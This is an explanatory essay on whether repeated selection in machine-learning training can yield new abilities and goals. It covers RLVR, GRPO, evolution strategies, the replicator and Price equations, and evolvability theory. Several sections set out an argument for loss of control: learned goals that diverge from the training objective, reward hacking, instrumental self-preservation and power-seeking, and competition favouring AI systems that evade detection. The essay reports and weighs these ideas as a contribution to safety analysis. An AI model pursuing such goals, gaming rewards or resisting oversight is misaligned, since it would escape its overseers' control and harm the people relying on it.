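# Whether repeated selection and adaptation can give machine learning systems new capabilities and goals

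## The question and the argument behind it

In machine learning, engineers train a program instead of writing out its rules. Training methods differ in their mathematics, but nearly all of them repeat the same short loop: propose a candidate or a small change, score it, and keep or adjust it according to the score. Natural selection works in roughly the same way, and over a few billion years it produced eyes, wings and animals that want things, none of which anybody specified. Whether the loop can do something similar in machines involves three questions: whether it yields abilities that nobody specified, whether it can go on yielding them, and whether it yields systems that pursue goals, perhaps goals their makers never chose. Some researchers answer yes to all three and conclude that people could lose control of advanced AI.

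### The loop in three versions

An evolutionary algorithm is the version closest to biology. For example, a program might use one to produce a neural network that plays a simple video game. A neural network is a set of small connected computing units, and the strengths of the connections, called weights, determine what it does. The program starts with a hundred networks with random weights, lets each one play, and records its points. It keeps the ten best, fills the other ninety places with copies of them, adds a little random noise to the copies' weights, and starts the next round. The program needs only the final scores, so nobody has to judge individual moves.

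Three terms from biology describe this cycle. Variation means that candidates differ, here because of the noise. Heredity means that later candidates resemble the earlier ones they derive from, here because of the copying. Selection means keeping or copying some variants more than others because they score better on a criterion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) takes the conditions for evolution from the geneticist Richard Lewontin and states them without mentioning genes: variants differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. On this account, web browsers evolve and AI systems can too.

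Most neural networks are produced by gradient training, which adjusts a single network. The program shows the network an example with a known answer, such as a photograph of a cat, and a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from "cat". The program then uses calculus to find which direction of slight change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the size of the step. The program repeats this with the next example. Gradient training has no population and no random mutation, so the word "selection" describes it only loosely, though it is mathematically related to selection under certain assumptions.

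Reinforcement learning is for tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but somebody can score an attempt. The system has a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into actions or text. After the policy acts, the system receives a reward, a number that scores what happened. The training program then adjusts the system's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely in similar situations, and the policy tries again. The variation comes from chance in the policy, which can produce different actions in the same situation. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) points out that the engineer provides the reward function, whereas biologists trace an animal's motives back to evolution.

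All three versions score a system only on situations that come up in training. Its behaviour in other situations depends on generalisation, which is how behaviour learned on one set of inputs carries over to others, and no step of the loop checks this directly.

### How a language model goes through the loop

A current language model goes through the loop in two main stages. The first, pre-training, is gradient training on text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) lists three fairly small models, of about eight billion weights each, whose developers pre-trained them on roughly 15 to 36 trillion tokens. Pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International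 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which is a language model after pre-training and before any reinforcement learning. It is good at continuing text, and any skill it has at answering questions is a by-product.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. Between the first stage and this one, developers usually run a shorter round of gradient training on worked examples, so that the model starts with some idea of what an answer looks like. The reward can come from two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores each answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores it, for example by testing whether a sum matches the known result or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on this stage, recommends the automatic check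 wherever one exists. The check takes little compute and gives the same score every time, while a learned scorer is an approximation with flaws that the model being trained can exploit. But many things people want from a model, such as general helpfulness, have no such check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers chose RLVR because every prompt in their training set had an automatic check.

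In a single RLVR cycle, as *ReSyn* (2026) describes it, the program draws a question and has the model generate several attempts at it. A verifier gives each attempt a 1 or a 0. A gradient step then makes the attempts that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used sixteen attempts per prompt. Suppose four of the sixteen are correct, giving an average score of 0.25. In the family of methods that this model and Mellum2 both use, the program compares each attempt with its group's average, so a correct attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25, before some rescaling. If all sixteen fail, every difference is zero, and that question adds nothing to the update. The verifier does not check how an attempt reached its answer, so a lucky guess gets the same 1 as a sound proof.

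Mathematics and code were the natural starting points for RLVR, but it is now used on many other tasks. The Nemotron 3 Ultra training included terminal use, office tasks, software engineering, web search, tool use, safety and ordinary chat, with single attempts of up to 48,000 tokens and later 64,000. One step of the argument below concerns what such long and varied tasks select for.

### A better score, a new ability, a goal

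Discussions of training often conflate three things. The first is a better score. A model that solved 20 problems out of 100 last month and solves 60 now may have learned something new, but the score alone can't distinguish this from other explanations. The model may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, the test questions may have been in its training data, or the checker may be wrongly accepting some of its answers.

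A score is supposed to be evidence of an ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has an ability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks because they do not take current models to be agents. Any test of an ability needs a set of cases and a rule for what counts as success, and the result is informative only to the extent that these match the ability. For example, spotting a forged Yuan vase is evidence that someone can spot forged Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

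Two papers suggest ways to tell when an ability is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates problems that a model has practically no chance of solving from those it solves reliably, with an unstable band in between. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) draws a related line between latent abilities, which the right prompt or a direct intervention on the model's internal activity can bring out, and absent ones, which need training. Raising a success rate from 5 per cent to 90 is therefore a different achievement from raising it from nothing, even if the test score rises by about the same amount. An improvement from 5 per cent to 90 helps somebody who gets one attempt a great deal, but adds little for somebody who can draw a thousand attempts and check them all.

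Whether a system has a goal of its own is a separate question. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised for from what the system itself optimises for. For example, people designed the bottle cap to keep water in, but nothing inside the cap compares outcomes and chooses one. The paper reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that searches internally among options, using a criterion represented inside it. On this definition, even a network that classifies images very accurately is generally not an optimiser.

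AI agents are models that developers connect to tools, such as a browser and a memory, so that they can work through a task with little supervision. An agent told to book a flight does pursue a goal in some sense, but the goal came from the user's instruction and may disappear with it. The argument for concern is about goals that a system acquires in training and keeps regardless of what the user asks for.

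### The argument in five steps

The argument goes as follows.

1. Selection for performance yields abilities that nobody specified.
2. It can keep doing so.
3. On long and varied tasks, it favours systems organised around goals.
4. Those goals can differ from the criterion that selection used.
5. Such goals, or competition among the systems, favour gaining power and persisting.

The argument for the first step is that the loop specifies how to score outcomes but not how to achieve them. Pre-training, for example, scores a model on predicting text. It doesn't instruct the model to learn arithmetic, but arithmetic helps the model predict a page of sums. The loop can build on an ability only if a crude early version appears somehow and improves the score.

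A fixed criterion becomes a problem at step 2. Once a game-playing network beats its one opponent every time, all further variants score the same and selection stops. Hamidi and Deacon argue that biological adaptation depends on two processes: optimisation towards an objective, and a separate production of novelty that has no objective and keeps opening new niches. If they are right, a training run with a set target has only the first, and something else (people, opponents, other programs) must keep supplying new problems. The argument for concern does not require endless progress, though, because a ceiling well above human ability would not weaken the later steps.

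Step 3 relies on the idea that planning can handle varied tasks more compactly than a list of reflexes. In a small, fixed environment, a set of reflexes is enough. But a task that takes several hundred actions and differs each time presents more situations than any list of reflexes could cover. A system can cope with situations it has never met if it represents an outcome, predicts where each action leads and chooses accordingly. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call this planning towards internally represented goals, and they include cases where the plan and the goal are only implicit in a network's weights. A very large store of flexible habits might do just as well, however. Whether the two would differ in practice depends partly on what "goal-directed" means. As a working definition, it describes behaviour best predicted by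 assuming that the system acts to bring about a certain outcome and adjusts when circumstances change.

For step 4, Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system that earns reward for reaching doors in a maze where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score, so training does not favor either goal, and the difference shows only when the system meets a blue door or a red object that isn't a door. The training objective is the criterion used to score the system during training, and the learned objective is whatever the trained system pursues, if it pursues anything. They also point to evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who sometimes decide against having children, but they offer this as an illustration and say that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny. Even without a mismatch between the learned and training objectives,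 a system can cause harm if the training objective differs from what the designers wanted. The system may then get a high score in a way they did not intend, which is known as reward hacking.

The fifth step has two independent routes, one of which goes through goals. Nearly any aim gives a system a reason to seek money, computing power and continued operation, because they help it achieve that aim. Things sought for this reason are called instrumental goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even harmless-looking aims can lead to self-preservation and power-seeking in this way.

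The other route is competition. Hendrycks argues that companies and armies will adopt whichever systems perform best, and that an agent ordered not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one ordered never to break it, so less scrupulous systems will spread. He uses "selfish" for behaviour that increases a system's own propagation at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no intention, just as a parasitic fluke can steer an ant up a blade of grass without intending to. This route can skip much of steps 3 and 4, but it requires a setting in which people no longer decide what spreads. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, discuss the distinction between a breeder scenario, in which people choose which systems to copy, and an ecosystem scenario, in which whatever spreads best gets copied. In the breeder scenario, people can refuse to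 copy a dangerous system, however well it performs.

### Which steps evidence can settle

The steps need different kinds of support. The first is empirical, once there is agreement on what counts as a new ability. The second is partly empirical and partly mathematical, because past progress cannot show that progress will continue. The third and fourth each combine a conceptual claim with an empirical one. The red doors example is enough to show that a learned objective can differ from the training objective, but experiments are needed to show how often this happens. The fifth is mostly conceptual at present. It relies on a general argument that resources help with most aims, and observation is mainly needed to establish whether real systems have the relevant sort of aims or face the relevant sort of competition.

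Ngo and colleagues defend reasoning ahead of the evidence. They argue that nobody can yet formally verify how a neural network will behave, and that the risks, if real, call for preparation before anyone observes them. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) grade the experiments separately from the theory. They hold that weak experimental support does not refute the theoretical arguments, because the effects may appear only in systems more capable than any yet tested. The logic is fair, but unless somebody says at what level of capability the effects ought to appear, no experiment can count against the theory.

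A reader may accept the first two steps but expect a very capable system with no goals of its own, or accept the first four but think that the goals will be too narrow or short-lived to make power worth seeking. If each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The conclusion is somewhat more likely than that because the competition route skips part of the chain. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) extends its own version of the argument one step further, to human disempowerment, which also requires that the attempt to gain power succeeds.

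In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) note that Boudry agrees with them that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be a grave threat. He disputes how close it is. They respond with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective prevention. That principle bears on what to do while the question is open, but it does not settle how close the threat is.

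## How selection and gradient learning are related

Arguments about what training will produce often borrow from biology, so it matters how closely gradient training resembles natural selection. Some similarities are exact, while others hold only when each change is very small. Recent experiments that train language models by random mutation show where the two processes differ.

### One round of selection

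The replicator equation describes selection without mutation. Suppose a variant makes up a share x of the population and has fitness f, the average number of copies it leaves. Its share in the next round is

x′ = x · f / f̄

where f̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. For example, take three variants:

| Variant | Share | Fitness | Share × fitness | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.26 |
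| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.42 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.9, the average fitness at the start. With the new shares, the average rises to about 2.58. The increase of 0.68 equals the variance in fitness (1.29) divided by the old average (1.9). This holds in general because the new average is the old average of f² divided by f̄, and the average of f² is the variance plus f̄². Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" (1930) is the classic statement of the link between variance and gains in fitness. If all variants have the same fitness, the variance is zero and selection doesn't change the average.

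George Price's equation of 1970 extends this to any trait z, such as body size or the value of a weight:

Δz̄ = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(f · Δz) / f̄

The first term is selection, and it is large when fitter variants have more of the trait. The second covers any difference Δz between a parent and its offspring, including differences caused by mutation and inherited learning. It is zero in the example above because the copies are exact.

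The calculation in the table is also Bayes' rule. Suppose three hypotheses have prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and an observation has a probability of 0.1 under the first, 0.2 under the second and 0.4 under the third. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood and divides by the total, which again gives 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. The multiplicative-weights algorithm, a method for making repeated decisions with several advisers, uses the same calculation. It multiplies each adviser's weight by a factor that depends on how good the latest advice was, then rescales the weights. Reinforcement learning would also fit this pattern if a program could adjust the probability of every answer separately, multiplying it by a factor that grows with the reward. But in a real network all answers depend on the same parameters, so making one answer more likely also changes the probabilities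 of the others.

Because multiplying zero always gives zero, a variant with no share stays at zero however fit it would have been, and so does a hypothesis with zero prior probability. Novelty therefore has to come from variation. A very rare variant takes many rounds to become common. One that is twice as fit as everything else and starts at one in a million needs about twenty rounds to reach half the population. A language model is slightly different because it gives nearly every possible answer some tiny probability. But if that probability is so small that the answer never appears in any practical number of attempts, training can't reward it directly.

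### Turning scores into a gradient

An evolution strategy is an evolutionary algorithm that uses random variants to estimate a gradient. The program makes N copies of a network with weights θ and adds noise σε to each copy's weights. The entries of ε come from a standard bell curve, and σ sets the size of the noise. It scores every copy, then moves the original weights towards the noise that went with high scores:

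θ ← θ + α · (1/Nσ) · Σ Rᵢεᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the score of copy i and α is the step size. To see why the sum estimates a gradient, let F(θ) be the score of a network with weights θ, and let F_σ(θ) be the average score of the cloud of noisy copies around it. Moving θ moves the whole cloud. The density of the cloud at θ + σε is proportional to exp(−|ε|²/2), and the logarithm of this density changes with θ at the rate ε/σ. Differentiating the average gives

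∇F_σ(θ) = E[F(θ + σε) · ε] / σ

and the sum over N copies is a sample estimate of the right-hand side. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, use this form. A case with one weight shows it working. Let the score be 3θ, with θ = 2 and σ = 0.1, and suppose that the two noise draws happen to be +1 and −1. The copies score 6.3 and 5.7, and the estimate is (6.3 − 5.7) / (2 × 0.1) = 3, which is the slope. The method needs no calculus inside the network, and the score can be a bare pass or fail.

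Reinforcement learning usually relies on the policy gradient, which has a similar derivation:

∇J(θ) = E[R(y) · ∇log π(y)]

J is the expected reward, y is an answer the model has generated, and π(y) is the probability of that answer under the current weights. In both formulas, the program samples something at random, scores it, and shifts the distribution towards samples that scored well. An evolution strategy samples weights, while the policy gradient samples answers. The policy gradient also needs ∇log π(y), the effect of each weight on the answer's log probability, which it computes by backpropagation. The two methods have slightly different objectives, since the evolution strategy improves the average score of a group of networks with similar weights and the policy gradient improves the expected score of a single network.

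### Small mutations and gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a closer link for a simpler procedure, with one network and no population. The program adds noise of size σ to every weight and checks the loss U. If the loss has not risen, it keeps the mutation. If the loss has risen by ΔU, it keeps the mutation with probability exp(−βΔU), where a larger β makes the test stricter. For very small mutations, the weights then follow

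dθ/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U + random noise

Averaged over many independent runs, this process is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Every mutation is as likely as its exact opposite, and one of the two usually goes uphill. The program rejects that one slightly more often, in proportion to the slope, so the network drifts downhill on average. If the program never accepts a worse network, the average drift still points straight downhill, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

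Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, the average of 1,000 mutation runs closely followed gradient descent, and a deeper network with 7,489 weights behaved the same way. But individual runs under a looser acceptance test looked little like gradient descent. The match also breaks down when mutations are large, and the proof does not cover populations of interacting networks or mutations that change a network's structure.

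Selection is also much less efficient than gradient learning. Under the strict test, one trial moves the network downhill by about 0.4σ on average, however many weights it has. The mutation has a length of about σ√n in a network with n weights, which is roughly 87σ for 7,489 weights and 32,000σ for a billion. Nearly all the movement in a large network is therefore perpendicular to the downhill direction.

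### Evolution strategies on language models

For years this seemed to rule out evolution strategies for large models. Earlier work had used 10,000 or more noisy copies per update on networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) adjusted all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using only 30 copies per update. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared the method with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the common form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt against its group's average. On a model with three billion weights, accuracy rose from 10.0 per cent to 60.5 per cent with the evolution strategy and to 32.5 per cent with the better of two GRPO versions.

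Later comparisons are much less one-sided. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, also used Countdown, but with a newer model that has four billion weights. Its accuracy rose from 20.5 per cent to 75.1 per cent after 100 evolution-strategy updates, and to 74.5 per cent with GRPO. Ba and colleagues generally found that GRPO did better when a model gets one attempt. Evolution strategies clearly work on large models, but their big advantage in the first results seems to depend on the model and the setup.

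It is puzzling that this works with so few copies, because each trial provides little information. In the game-playing example from the previous section, choosing ten survivors out of a hundred provides at most 44 bits, since there are about 2⁴⁴ ways to make the choice. A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit per attempt, and GRPO depends on the same small signal. In this respect, reinforcement learning is closer to natural selection than to pre-training, where the text supplies the correct next token at every position.

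GRPO makes better use of its one bit than an evolution strategy does because it is better at credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a system or an attempt caused the score. GRPO uses backpropagation to calculate how each weight affected the probability of an answer. An evolution strategy measures only whether one copy did better than another, and any useful change in that copy is mixed up with billions of irrelevant ones. Within an attempt, GRPO's credit assignment is still crude. It gives every token of an answer the same credit, so a mistaken step in a correct solution is reinforced as much as a good one.

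Hoy and colleagues calculated that, with 30 copies and four billion weights on an idealised landscape with a constant slope, less than one part in a hundred million of the squared movement per update follows the gradient. In their experiments, the evolution strategy moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did, in an almost perpendicular direction. Yet the two methods reached similar accuracy, and accuracy stayed high for models on the straight line between the two results. Their explanation is that most directions in weight space hardly affect the score, so the weights drift at random along them. A random-walk formula closely predicted the distance moved. Ba and colleagues add further evidence. When they returned the many weights that had changed slightly to their original values and kept the few large changes, most of the improvement survived.

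This wandering might still damage abilities that the training score doesn't measure. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reported that a model trained with an evolution strategy got steadily worse at an earlier skill, which they attributed to the large movement. But they tracked only one other task. Ba and colleagues found that their own models mostly kept their other skills, so they attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. Hoy and colleagues got mixed results after training a model on four tasks in turn. Its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 77.5 to 73.8 with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 with GRPO, but the evolution strategy did better on a test of following instructions. They also saw much more forgetting after 300 updates per task than after 100. Large movement alone probably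 doesn't cause forgetting, but two models with the same score on the training task can differ considerably on other tasks.

### What happens to diversity

Biological populations hold many variants at once, while GRPO trains one model, whose only diversity is in the answers it might give. That diversity tends to shrink during training as the model concentrates on answers that already earn reward. The remaining diversity is usually measured by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Ba and colleagues measured pass@k for both methods, with roughly equal computing budgets. The table gives average pass@1 followed by average pass@32, in per cent. The first three models were trained on school mathematics and tested on six varied benchmarks, and the last was trained on harder problems and tested on four mathematics benchmarks.

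| Model | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

GRPO is more accurate on a single attempt in every row, while the evolution strategy is more likely to succeed at least once in 32 attempts. The differences are small, and for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model the evolution strategy slightly lowered single-attempt accuracy and added only 0.1 points at 32 attempts. Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Best Guess*, found the same pattern in models of up to 32 billion weights, and the evolution strategies' advantage grew with the number of attempts. Their group also developed the method. For the largest models,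 they used reinforcement-learning versions that others had released, so differences in training setup may explain part of the gap.

Some of the advantage could come from the population. If two copies solve a problem with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and each makes one attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.91. For two attempts from a single model with the same average, 0.5, it is 0.75. But the program discards the copies after each update, and users get one model. Ba and colleagues prove that some of the benefit passes to that model if a reward-weighted mixture of the copies beats the old model by a large enough margin and the updated model's success rates are nearly as high as the mixture's. This kind of evolution strategy lacks the lasting lineages that let species explore different solutions over many generations.

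Averaging over a neighbourhood of weights may also discourage some ways of exploiting a reward. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes trained it to produce short strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for straying from the original model. The evolution strategy never did this. They suggest that a trick that works only for one exact setting of the weights fails in most noisy copies of the model, so it earns little reward on average. This is plausible for fragile tricks, but averaging offers no protection against a trick that works across the whole neighbourhood.

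### Inheriting what was learned

In Darwinian evolution, an animal's offspring inherit its genes but not what it learned. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck believed that offspring could also inherit acquired traits, and gradient training is Lamarckian in this sense, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses a model to compare how quickly the two kinds of inheritance allow adaptation. Individuals choose between two actions, each of which succeeds in only one state of the environment, and a lineage grows fastest when the fraction choosing an action matches the probability that it succeeds. When the environment shifts, the best fraction for one action rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way.

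With Darwinian selection alone, the population takes about 145 generations on average to remove 99 per cent of the growth it loses to poor adaptation. If learning also closes a tenth of the remaining gap per generation and the result is passed on, it takes 22 generations. In the third version, which Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, the system also generates variants of its behaviour, and an evaluator picks the best before learning starts. One variant per generation cuts the time to 6.2 generations, and ten cut it to 3.9.

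The ranking depends partly on how the model is set up. The model contains no mutation, so the Darwinian population can improve only as a rare lineage spreads, while learning always moves in the right direction by assumption. If learning closes less than about 8 per cent of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population is slower in the long run, because learning shrinks the differences in fitness that selection relies on. In a version of the model where the evaluator scores the wrong behaviour higher, extra search only makes the system reach that behaviour sooner. Selection on actual reproduction can eventually correct the population, provided some lineage still behaves correctly.

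### How much of biology carries over

Whether a fact about evolution applies to gradient training depends on why it is true. The need for variation follows from the replicator arithmetic, so it applies to any process that reweights existing options. The tendency to improve by small steps without foresight also applies, since Whitelam and colleagues showed that mutation and gradient descent follow the same average path when the steps are small enough. But facts that depend on sexual recombination, chance in small populations or competition between lineages have no obvious counterpart in the training of a single network.

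It is also unclear whether training is more like evolution or like learning within a lifetime. It resembles evolution in that both produce a capable system from a simple starting point by improving a score. But it can equally be compared to learning within a lifetime, in which case evolution corresponds to the series of model designs that engineers try. The popular analogy between human evolution and AI systems with unintended goals treats training as evolution, and how convincing it is depends partly on that choice.

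Biological variation is more complicated than random noise. In *Evolutionary Connectionism*, Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) point out that an organism's development determines which changes in its body a random mutation can produce, and that development evolves too. This raises the question of whether evolution can become better at evolving. They argue that selection on the interactions between genes can improve how the whole system adapts, in the same way that small local adjustments to the connections between simple parts can in a neural network. They use this comparison to look for a way around the standard answer, which is that selection can't prepare a species for an environment it has not yet met.

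Pre-training may play a similar role for language models by arranging the weights so that random changes are more often useful. Ba and colleagues found that cutting the population from 64 copies to 16 lowered the average training reward by 0.035 in a model with half a billion weights, but by only 0.003 in one with three billion. They suggest that helpful changes lie closer together around the weights of larger pre-trained models. If so, the success of evolution strategies on language models shows that mutation and selection can refine a system that gradient training has already built, but is much weaker evidence that they could build one of that size from random weights.

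## What learning theory says repeated selection can find

Suppose a task has ten steps, and a program that guesses at random gets each step right one time in ten. If the program earns a reward only when all ten steps are right, it needs about 10¹⁰ attempts on average to earn one. If it earns a reward for each correct step and keeps that step, it needs about ten attempts per step, or 100 altogether. Selection helps in the second case because it saves partial progress. In the first case, every attempt before the first complete success scores zero, so selection can't favor attempts that got more steps right. A later section describes an experiment that tested this contrast with self-copying programs in a system called Avida.

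Learning theory studies the general version of this problem, namely which kinds of task a learner can master with a feasible amount of time and data. "Feasible" usually means polynomial in the size n of the problem, so the time and data needed may grow like n² but not like 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

### From learning to evolving

The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown function from a known class labels examples drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The learner must produce a hypothesis that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples. A class is learnable if some program can do this in polynomial time for every function in the class. If the class contains |H| functions, any of them that fits (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε random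 examples meets this standard. Suppose there are 20 possible conditions, and the unknown rule labels an example "yes" when all the conditions in a particular subset hold. There are 2²⁰ such rules, about a million, but 169 examples are enough for 90 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, because a rule that is wrong more than a tenth of the time would almost certainly fail on at least one of them.

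A PAC learner can use the details of each example, but natural selection acts only on an organism's overall performance, which determines whether it survives. Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) builds a theory of evolution on this restriction.

In his model, an organism meets conditions x, a list of n values that are each −1 or +1, such as whether each of n proteins is present. For every x there is an ideal response f(x), also −1 or +1. The organism's actual response r(x) comes from its representation, which plays the part of a genome. Its performance is

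Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x)

where D(x) is how often the conditions x occur. Each agreement counts as +1 and each disagreement as −1, so an organism that responds correctly 80 per cent of the time has a performance of 0.6.

In each generation, a mutation procedure proposes a neighbourhood of variants of r. Populations are limited, so the neighbourhood can contain only polynomially many variants. Each variant is tested on a random sample of conditions to estimate its performance. A variant is beneficial if it beats r by at least a tolerance t, and neutral if it is not beneficial but is at most t worse than r. If any variants are beneficial, a randomly chosen one replaces r. Otherwise, a neutral variant, which may be r itself, takes its place.

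A class of ideal functions is evolvable over D if some type of representation and some mutation procedure bring performance above 1 − ε with probability above 1 − ε. They must do this for every function in the class and from every starting point, with the neighbourhood size, sample size and number of generations all polynomial in n and 1/ε. The tolerance also has polynomial limits, so selection can't rely on improvements too small to detect or start afresh by accepting a huge drop in performance.

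### What can evolve and what cannot

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all inputs are equally likely. These are rules that respond +1 when every condition in some subset holds. A mutation adds a condition, removes one, or swaps one for another, which gives about n² possible mutations. Suppose the ideal rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3:

| Conditions the organism requires | Share of wrong responses | Performance |
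|---|---|---|
| none | 7/8 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 |

An organism with no conditions responds far too often, so adding even the irrelevant condition 4 raises its score. Replacing condition 4 with condition 1 raises the score again, as does each correct condition added after that, so selection can reach the whole rule in steps.

However, a rule with 40 conditions applies to only about one input in 10¹², so an organism that almost never responds is nearly perfect by this model's measure. It therefore counts as evolved, even though it may miss every case in which the rule applies.

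Parity functions are the standard example of a class that is not evolvable. A parity function outputs +1 when an odd number of the inputs in some hidden subset are +1, so changing any one of those inputs flips the output. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs. An organism that has identified 49 of 50 relevant inputs therefore has a performance of zero, the same as one that has identified none.

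No choice of representation avoids this. The squares of any response rule's correlations with all 2ⁿ parity functions add up to 1, so a rule can have a correlation of t or more with at most 1/t² of them. If n is 100 and selection can detect a correlation of 0.001, each test distinguishes at most a million possible targets from the other 10³⁰. Covering them all would take about 10²⁴ tests. But a PAC learner can learn parity easily, because each labelled example gives it a linear equation about the hidden subset, and a little over 100 random examples are usually enough to solve for it. Parity is hard to evolve because selection uses only a total score, which loses the equations that individual examples provide.

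In 2008, Vitaly Feldman proved that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if it can be learned from correlational statistical queries. A learner using these queries never sees individual examples. It proposes a function φ and receives the average value of f(x)·φ(x), where f is the ideal function, accurate to within some tolerance. Anything evolvable can be learned this way because a variant's performance is such an average. Feldman proved the converse by designing representations whose mutations act as queries. Roughly, a mutation mixes a little of φ into the organism's responses, which helps only if φ correlates with the ideal function. Whether the mutation spreads answers the query, and the representation records the answer. Nobody claims that DNA works like this, so a proof that a class is evolvable shows only that some suitable representation exists.

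The distribution of conditions also matters. Diochnos (2021), in *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism*, cites his earlier proof that Valiant's procedure works when every condition holds independently with the same probability, whatever that probability is. But Feldman (2011) proved that no procedure can evolve conjunctions under every distribution if selection just counts right and wrong answers. He also showed that, with a suitable graded score, a simple mutation procedure works under every distribution for rules that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, provided that the inputs don't fall too close to the threshold. Conjunctions can be written as rules of this kind. Partial credit also made the target reachable in the ten-step task.

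Valiant suggested that evolution proceeds in stages, each toward a target that earlier stages and the environment happen to have made evolvable. This is an attractive explanation of how complex organs could arise, but the theory is much better developed mathematically than experimentally. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), who simulated the model on six classes of function, described it as largely untested.

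The evolution strategies in the previous section face almost the same restriction, since they use only the total score of each noisy copy. Gradient training uses more information because each update depends on the details of particular examples. It loses some of this advantage when it averages over large batches, and in practice it also has difficulty learning parities over many inputs.

### Why "no free lunch" is not a barrier

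The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, appear to rule out any general account of what selection can find. They show that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to a finite set of candidates.

For example, if three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible ways to assign the scores. Any method that tests two of the candidates finds a 1 in exactly six of the eight, whichever two it tests and even if it uses the first result to choose the second candidate. In larger cases, a method that moves towards better scores does no better, averaged over all possible assignments, than one that moves towards worse scores.

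The average gives equal weight to every assignment, and almost all of them are random lists in which one candidate's score carries no information about any other's. Real problems are rarely like this. Slightly changing one weight in a neural network usually changes the network's score slightly, and a method that exploits this will beat random search. The same method does worse than random search on problems where nearby scores are misleading, but this hardly matters if those problems seldom come up. Structure alone is not enough, though. Parity has a very simple structure, but comparing the scores of neighbouring candidates doesn't reveal it.

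### Peaks that are hard to reach

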